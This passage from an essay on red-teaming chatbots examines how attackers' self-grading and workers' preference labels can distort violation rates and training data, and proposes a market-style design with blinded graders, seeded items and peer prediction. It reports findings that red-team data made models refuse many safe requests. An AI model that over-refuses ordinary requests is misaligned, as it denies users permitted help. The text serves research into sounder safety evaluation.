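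A drop in effort could have reduced the violations found per hour from 1.8 to 0.45 with no change in the model, although the model may well have become much safer. An attacker who succeeds with 10% of attempts finds 1.8 violations an hour by making 18 attempts and 0.45 by making 4.5. Meta's red-teamers included employees, contract workers and outside vendors, who may have had different reasons to work fast. A success bonus could raise the hourly number by making people try harder, practice would tend to raise it, and boredom over several months could lower it.

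False claims also matter more as the number falls. If each person made one false claim every five hours throughout, the real figures would be 1.6 and 0.25, a fall of 84% rather than the reported 75%.

On the same measure, participants in the Korean study by Kim and colleagues found about 3.5 violations an hour, or 4.4 counting ambiguous attempts. They were looking for a different kind of harm and graded it themselves, so the higher rate doesn't show that their chatbots were twice as vulnerable as the early Llama 2.

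Meta also found that, on average, 90% of the violating prompts from earlier rounds no longer worked on each new version. The attackers' speed does not directly affect this figure, but it covers only attacks the developers already knew about.

### How attackers' choices reached training

Anthropic trained its chatbots to earn good scores from the harm-scoring model, a type of preference model, so the attackers' choices between replies also shaped the chatbots.

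*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a main dataset with 42,000 red-team comparisons. Workers could say how strongly they preferred a reply, and the researchers dropped the weakest preferences but weighted the rest equally. They did not filter workers by the accuracy of their labels. When they checked later, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The 63% figure apparently includes choices about helpfulness as well as harm.

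Choices between two replies are harder to exaggerate than ratings. A worker who wants every attack to look successful can rate them all 4, but must still pick one reply from each pair. However, the conversation continued from the chosen reply, so an attacker might have picked the one that was easier to build on, even if the other was more harmful.

*Constitutional AI* (2022), another Anthropic paper, describes a model trained to predict the attacker's final 0-to-4 self-grade from the full conversation. The researchers used its predictions as one measure of how harmful their newer chatbots were. They trained it to minimise squared error, which pushes its predictions towards the average grade for similar conversations. Random errors would mostly average out, but if attackers typically graded such conversations half a point too high, the predictions would also be about half a point too high.

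### What wrong labels could teach a model

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to avoid replies that attackers claimed as violations and to imitate the rest. A false claim teaches it to avoid a harmless reply, and many false claims could make it refuse harmless requests. If attackers miss a violation, the chatbot learns to imitate a harmful reply. If the developer trains only on the claimed attempts, the chatbot doesn't learn to imitate that reply, but it doesn't learn to avoid it either.

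Errors that cluster in one kind of harm could have a larger effect there than the overall error rate suggests. For example, a filter trained on the stereotype labels of Adversarial Nibbler's entrants would probably block many more images than one trained on the raters' labels. Labels that depend on the wording of a request can also mislead a model, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* warns that attackers could exploit the resulting sensitivity to phrasing.

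Making graders choose between two replies creates a different problem, which honest grading does not solve. Chehbouni and colleagues read 4,200 replies that Anthropic's workers had marked as the less harmful of a pair. They judged 44% of these replies harmful and another 45% unhelpful, for example because they were nonsense or misunderstood the question. Only 12% were what a developer would want, such as refusals for safety reasons. The workers had often picked correctly between two bad replies. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, found the same problem in PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset, where an AI judge classed 82% of the preferred replies as unsafe. They removed the pairs with unsafe preferred replies before training but did not test how much difference this made.

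Chehbouni and colleagues also trained three older models on Anthropic's data. After training on the helpfulness data alone, GPT-2 Large refused about 0.1% of both safe and unsafe requests. With the red-team data included, it refused 61% of unsafe requests but also 34% of safe ones. The other two models refused 16% and 26% of safe requests. The test used safe requests that superficially resemble unsafe ones, so refusals in ordinary use would be rarer.

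The experiment does not show that false claims caused those extra refusals, although they might be expected to. It compared training with and without the red-team data, not with accurate and inaccurate labels. *Constitutional AI* suggests a simpler cause, that the workers had to judge only harm. An evasive reply is harmless, so the preference model probably learned to reward evasion even when the workers chose correctly.

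### Has anyone measured the damage?

No published study appears to have trained one model on attackers' self-grades and another on independent grades of the same attempts. The closest evidence comes from research on label noise, meaning errors in training labels, where researchers usually add the errors themselves.

Random errors do surprisingly little damage. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models, which score replies much as Anthropic's preference model did. Replacing half of the training labels with random ones lowered the average score on a standard test from 84% to 76%. Scores on the safety part of the test stayed above 74% in every condition except the one with completely random labels.

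Errors in carefully chosen labels are much more damaging. *SAFER* (2025) reversed between 0.5% and 5% of the labels in a preference dataset. With one method of choosing the labels, raising the share from 0.5% to 5% lowered the safety scores of two reward models by about 12 points each.

A self-grader's errors probably fall between these extremes. An attacker who wants to succeed will tend to err in one direction, so the errors aren't random, but nobody has selected them to do the most damage. Many will be in borderline cases, where one wrong label matters little but consistent errors in the same direction could shift the boundary the model learns for the rule.

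*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) uses a method that could test how attackers' grading errors affect chatbot safety. It reverses harm labels at set error rates, trains reward models on the resulting labels, and then measures the safety of chatbots trained with those reward models. Researchers could replace the artificial errors with the ones that attackers make.

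*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) looked for existing errors, instead of adding them, in 160,800 of Anthropic's training comparisons covering helpfulness and harm. An AI judge found fault with 15% of a random sample. The researchers then flagged the most suspicious-looking 5% of records and repaired or removed those the judge considered wrong. A model trained on the cleaned data agreed with the human labels in the test set 69.0% of the time, up from 68.5%.

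That small gain does not show that wrong labels are harmless, because most of the data was never checked and the test measured agreement with human preferences, not safety. The AI judge's verdicts are also debatable, since any two of the three AI models that checked the test data agreed on only 60% to 68% of pairs.

The study also suggests why scattered errors do limited damage. After training on the uncleaned data, the model preferred the reply marked as better in only 41% of the comparisons that the AI judge called mislabeled, compared with 71% of clean ones. Correct labels on similar conversations apparently outweighed the wrong ones. If most attackers made the same mistake, there would be few correct labels to outweigh it. Song and colleagues' method might not find such mistakes either, because it mainly detects records that conflict with similar ones.

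## What arrangement would give sounder data?

*Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models*, an April 2024 paper by the ZEW economists Rehse, Valet and Walter, proposes dividing a red-teaming exercise among four separate parties. It responds to the EU's AI Act, which requires adversarial testing of the riskiest general-purpose models but leaves the details to later standards. Under the proposal, red-teamers attack the model. Validators, the equivalent of independent graders, check that each attack fits the use being tested, decide whether the output was unwanted and rate its severity. An organiser recruits both groups and provides their platform. The developer supplies the model and pays, but stays independent of the other parties.

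In a sounder arrangement, an attacker's reward would rise with the harm and novelty of what they found. Rehse and colleagues noted that companies often just asked red-teamers to evaluate their own success, citing Anthropic's 2022 exercise, and argued that this makes it hard to pay attackers sensibly.

The proposal does not cover how to pay the validators, which is a serious gap because the rest of the scheme depends on their verdicts. The developer would also commission the organiser, much as companies hire their own financial auditors. The pollution auditors in Gujarat who filed false reports worked on similar terms.

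According to ZEW's *AI Act*, a press release about the proposal, developers pay less when the evaluation finds fewer failures, which encourages them to test their models thoroughly beforehand. But this pricing also gives them a reason to prefer an organiser whose validators reject many claims. A regulator could remove that reason by charging a fixed fee and assigning organisers at random, as the Gujarat researchers did with auditors. Developers would then save nothing by fixing failures early, though they would still want to avoid a bad published result.

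The same three economists later ran experiments in which the novelty reward backfired. Those experiments tested the attackers' pay but not the validators' role, because a program did the scoring.

### From attack to verdict

The design below keeps the four roles, drops the novelty reward and adds rules for the graders.

1. The organiser writes down what counts as a violation, tries the rule on a few dozen transcripts and fixes any unclear wording.
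2. For every attempt, the attacker writes a short note on context and records whether the attempt broke the rule and, if so, which part.
3. The organiser locks these answers and draws a random sample of the unclaimed attempts.
4. Three blinded graders judge all the claimed attempts and the sample, in mixed order.
5. An adjudicator decides any case on which the graders disagree.
6. The organiser pays attackers for claims that the graders or adjudicator uphold, and pays graders the same for a yes as for a no.
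7. The organiser publishes the attackers' own grades beside the independent ones.

Blinding should also hide whether the attacker claimed a success. Attackers therefore have to write a context note for every attempt, because a note attached only to claimed successes would reveal the claim. The note should give facts, such as the local meaning of a nickname, without arguing about whether the attack worked. The organiser also hides which part of the rule the attacker chose, and the graders choose for themselves. Comparing the two choices for each transcript would show whether attackers and graders disagree mostly about one part, such as stereotypes.

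Sending every split vote to the adjudicator can correct errors in both directions, unlike the contest appeals described earlier.

An adjudicator can be careless or biased too. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) object that when the technology site Slashdot let some users rate other users' ratings, it still had to motivate those users to do so honestly. The same problem applies to adjudicators, but they handle far fewer cases than graders do, so they have time to write reasons that outsiders can check. The adjudicator should not work for the developer, and the organiser should keep the graders' original votes.

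### Paying the attackers

If attackers lose nothing when a claim is rejected, they have no reason to hold any claims back. Judging 1,000 attempts would take 100 hours in total if three graders each spent two minutes on every attempt.

A small deduction for rejected claims would discourage hopeless ones. Suppose an upheld claim earns $2 and a rejected one costs 20 cents. An attacker would gain on average from any claim with more than about a 9% chance of success, so most doubtful cases would still reach the graders. An organiser should probably leave the deduction out of the first round, until it knows how reliable the graders are.

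Paying attackers according to the graders' verdicts also rewards them for learning what graders accept. Over several rounds of a contest like Adversarial Nibbler, attackers would probably submit more sexual images and stop looking for stereotypes, which the raters almost always rejected. The organiser can limit this shift by setting aside paid time for each kind of harm. Paying only once for the same attack on the same behaviour can limit repetition.

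Walter suggests another way to get variety, which is to have attackers explore broadly before they concentrate on eliciting harm. An organiser could pay by the hour in the first stage and add the success bonus in the second. Walter's experiments did not test this.

### Checking graders with known answers

Paying graders the same for a yes or a no removes the reason to favour one verdict, but it also lets them earn the full fee without reading anything. One remedy is to mix in seeded items, which are transcripts whose correct verdicts the organiser already knows.

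Suppose each grader judges 50 seeded items, half of them violations, mixed in with the real ones. A grader who guesses, or who gives the same answer every time, will get about 25 right. One who is right 90% of the time will get about 45. If the organiser pays a bonus to anyone with at least 40 correct answers, the accurate grader will earn it about 99% of the time and the guesser almost never. The bonus favours neither verdict, because each is correct for half the seeded items.

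The main weakness is that items with known answers tend to be easy. Experts will agree on how to grade an outright refusal or a working recipe for a poison, but a grader can get those right and still be careless or biased about borderline cases. The organiser can make the test harder by adding cases that an adjudicator settled in earlier exercises. The organiser also has to replace the items regularly, because graders may recognise them or tell each other about them.

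Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, say that using enough seeded items to motivate a crowd is very wasteful. The amount of waste depends on the number of graders, because each one needs enough seeded items for a fair test. If each needs 50, three graders who read 450 real transcripts each need 150 seeded gradings in total, about a tenth of their work. If 150 people read nine real transcripts each, the organiser would need 7,500 seeded gradings to check 1,350 real ones.

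### Paying graders for agreement

With a large crowd of graders, an organiser can compare their verdicts with one another instead of with known answers. Paying graders for matching verdicts, the obvious method, can penalise honesty. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a rater who has a bad experience with a product still expects the next rater to have a good one 54% of the time. A rater paid only for matching will therefore hide the bad experience.

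The problem is worse when violations are rare. Suppose that 5% of transcripts contain a violation and that graders judge 90% of transcripts correctly. A grader who thinks they have found a violation should expect a second grader to agree only 36% of the time, because most apparent violations would be mistakes. The grader would do better to answer "no violation" every time.

Peer prediction pays for agreement only when the agreement is informative. In Miller and colleagues' version, the organiser turns each verdict into a forecast of another grader's verdict and pays according to the forecast's accuracy. In the example above, a verdict of "violation" becomes a forecast that the second grader has a 36% chance of also saying "violation", while a verdict of "no violation" puts that chance at about 10%. A grader who has seen an apparent violation believes the 36% forecast, so they earn the most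 on average by reporting the violation honestly, provided the other grader is honest too. The organiser needs good estimates of how common violations are and how accurate graders are, which a new exercise may not have.

Dasgupta and Ghosh found a simpler formula for yes-or-no verdicts that does not need those estimates:

Points = A − B

Here A is 1 if two graders give the same verdict on a transcript and 0 if they don't. B is the rate at which they would match by chance, given how often each says yes. The organiser calculates B from other transcripts, using a different set for each grader. The table shows the formula's results for the same example if the second grader is honest.

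| What the grader does | Actual matches | Matches expected by chance | Average points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reads carefully and is right 90% of the time | 82% | 76% | 0.06 |
| Always answers "no violation" | 86% | 86% | 0 |
| Always answers "violation" | 14% | 14% | 0 |

With the subtraction, only the careful grader earns anything. If the organiser paid for matches alone, the grader who never reads anything would earn more than the careful one.

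The reward for care is small here because violations are rare. It rises to about 0.32 points per transcript if 56% of transcripts are violations, as in the invented exercise costed below. This gives an organiser who uses this formula another reason to mix claimed and unclaimed attempts.

Collusion is the biggest weakness. Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that graders don't know whose verdicts the organiser will compare with theirs. If two graders agree to answer "violation" whenever a transcript has an odd number of words, their verdicts will always match, although they would match only half the time by chance. Each then earns 0.50 points per transcript, more than eight times what an honest grader earns in the table.

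Graders could get a similar result without speaking to each other, for example if they all searched for swear words instead of reading the transcripts. The organiser would catch them by including some polite violations and some harmless swearing among the seeded items. Dasgupta and Ghosh also show that honest work becomes essentially the only stable outcome in their model if there is some chance that a trusted grader has judged each transcript. However, their model does not include graders who rely on a shared cue like swearing.

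*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) proposes a scoring method designed to protect honest minority opinions. Graders give their own answer and predict how others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than they predicted. If graders predict that 20% of them will find a joke hateful and 35% do, the answer "hateful" scores well even though most graders disagreed with it. This could suit disputes about hate speech, where members of the targeted group may see something that most graders miss.

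The method has some experimental support outside red teaming. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes surveys in which people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, when a third of the items did not exist. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to know the invented items, and paying people by their scores led them to answer more truthfully. But the original method relies on a very large number of people answering each question, as Dasgupta and Ghosh point out, so three graders per transcript are far too few.

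For an exercise with three graders, seeded items are a better choice than peer prediction. They take only a few extra hours, and three people who work together could easily coordinate their answers under peer prediction. Peer prediction makes more sense for a large crowd of strangers.

### What the design would cost

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts and claim that 350 of them produced violations. Three graders each judge all 350, plus a random 100 of the 650 unclaimed attempts. That makes 1,350 gradings, which take 45 hours at two minutes each.

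The graders and adjudicator uphold 245 of the 350 claims and find violations in five of the 100 unclaimed attempts they check. If the same 5% rate holds for all 650 unclaimed attempts, about 32.5 of them are violations. The estimated success rate is therefore (245 + 32.5) / 1,000, or 27.75%, compared with the 35% that attackers claimed.

Because the graders read only a sample of the unclaimed attempts, this estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 2.6 points. Grading another 100 attempts would take 10 hours and reduce the margin to about 1.6 points.

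If the organiser only wanted the success rate, the three graders could have read a random 450 of the 1,000 attempts in the time it took to grade every claim, with a margin of error of about 3.1 percentage points. The main reason to grade every claim is that the attackers' pay depends on the grades.

Seeded items and adjudication add to the cost. Anthropic's reviewers agreed in roughly 80% of pairs. At that rate, three graders would split on 30% of transcripts, sending 135 of the 450 to the adjudicator.

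| Work | Number | Minutes each | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grading claimed attempts | 1,050 | 2 | 35 |
| Grading unclaimed attempts | 300 | 2 | 10 |
| Grading seeded items | 150 | 2 | 5 |
| Adjudicating split votes | 135 | 5 | 11.25 |
| Total | | | 61.25 |

Independent grading costs about $1,840 at $30 an hour. Rejecting 105 claims saves only $210 in $2 bonuses, so the organiser is paying mostly for better data.

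Two minutes per grading is also a low estimate. Nibbler's raters took about five minutes for each prompt and image, and *STAR*'s annotators took nearly six for each conversation. At five minutes per grading, the total rises to about 136 hours.

An organiser can save some of that time by having two graders read each transcript and calling in the third only when they disagree. The majority verdict is the same as if all three had read everything. If the first two graders agree on 80% of transcripts, this takes 990 gradings instead of 1,350, which saves 12 hours at two minutes each. However, the organiser would miss cases where the third grader would have disagreed with the other two, and those cases would not reach the adjudicator.

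### A version for small teams

A team that cannot afford outside graders can have its attackers grade one another's transcripts without knowing who made each attack. If six attackers made the 1,000 attempts and divided the 450 selected transcripts equally, with nobody grading their own, each person would grade 75. At two minutes per transcript, that would take each of them two and a half hours.

Google DeepMind used a similar arrangement in *STAR* and paid people for their time. A small team should probably also pay for time rather than for successes. If each success earned a bonus, attackers might approve one another's doubtful claims in the hope of getting the same treatment. If successful attackers shared a fixed pot, graders might be too strict, because rejecting a colleague's claim would increase everyone else's share.

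Hourly pay does not make the graders neutral. They share an employer, have probably discussed what counts as a success and may all want the project to find failures. In a group of six, they may also recognise a colleague's style.

The team can check for a shared bias by asking one outsider to regrade 50 randomly chosen transcripts, which would take less than two hours. If the attackers found violations in 30 of them and the outsider in 20, the team should correct its own rate before publishing it. But a sample of 50 would probably miss a small bias.

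### What to publish

In the costed example, readers could calculate from the published data that graders rejected 30% of the attackers' claims. They could also estimate that attackers recognised about 88% of violations and wrongly claimed about 15% of harmless attempts. An organiser could use those two estimates to correct the success rate of a later self-graded exercise with similar attackers. An anonymous breakdown by attacker would show whether a few people made most of the rejected claims.

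The organiser should publish each grader's verdict as well as the final one, the scores on seeded items, and the number of verdicts the adjudicator changed. It should also publish the hours worked and money spent, because Rehse and colleagues want red teaming to measure how much effort it takes to elicit unwanted behaviour in a particular use. A success rate of 27.75% means the behaviour is easier to elicit if attackers spent two minutes on each attempt than if they spent two hours.

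Every exercise needs a rule for what counts as a success. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) lists this criterion among the basic questions to ask about any exercise, along with which model people attacked and which risks they were looking for.

Attackers' instructions can also affect the result. Feffer and colleagues took instructions from five real exercises, rewrote them in 45 versions and had an AI attacker use each version against five models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they explicitly defined harm. Human attackers may respond differently, but if an organiser adds a written definition to the instructions, as this design requires, a lower success rate may not mean the model is safer.

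Feffer and colleagues note that some organisers withhold instructions to prevent misuse. These organisers could usually still publish the definition of a violation and the instructions to graders, which are less useful to a criminal than a list of successful attacks.

A red-teaming report should describe the pay scheme for the same reason it should include the instructions. Kaur and colleagues found that some of the studies they reviewed did not describe their pay scheme, and they offer a reporting template and a public repository for such details. The report should state what attackers, graders and the adjudicator earned, what could change those amounts and who provided the money.

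### Which parts have evidence behind them?

In the table, "tested in red teaming" means that the element was used in an exercise with published results, even if nobody compared it with an alternative. "Untested" is qualified with "apparently" because companies may have run tests they did not publish.

| Element | Status | Closest evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent graders | Tested in red teaming | Anthropic's 2022 exercise, Nibbler and *STAR* |
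| Grading a random sample that includes unclaimed attempts | Tested in red teaming | Anthropic's three reviewers |
| Context notes for graders | Apparently untested | OpenAI collects such notes but has not reported their effect on verdicts |
| Blinded graders | Tested elsewhere | Medical trials that compared blinded and unblinded assessors |
| Paying attackers on independent verdicts | Tested in red teaming | Nibbler and the Gray Swan contests |
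| Deductions for rejected claims | Tested elsewhere | HackerOne deducts reputation points, not money |
| Novelty reward (left out of the design) | Tested in red teaming | Two experiments in which it lowered harassment scores |
| Same pay for yes and no | Tested in red teaming | *STAR* paid annotators for their time |
| Seeded items | Tested in red teaming | Nibbler used them to measure raters' accuracy |
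| Accuracy bonus for graders | Tested elsewhere | Gujarat, together with other reforms |
| Peer prediction formula | Apparently untested in red teaming | Mathematical proofs by Dasgupta and Ghosh |
| Bayesian truth serum | Tested elsewhere | Surveys with invented items |
| Adjudicator for split votes | Tested in red teaming | *STAR*'s arbitrators, who added a third rating but did not overrule anyone |
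| Attackers grading one another instead of outside graders | Apparently untested | *STAR* participants did both jobs, but in a much larger group |
| The complete design | Apparently untested | None |
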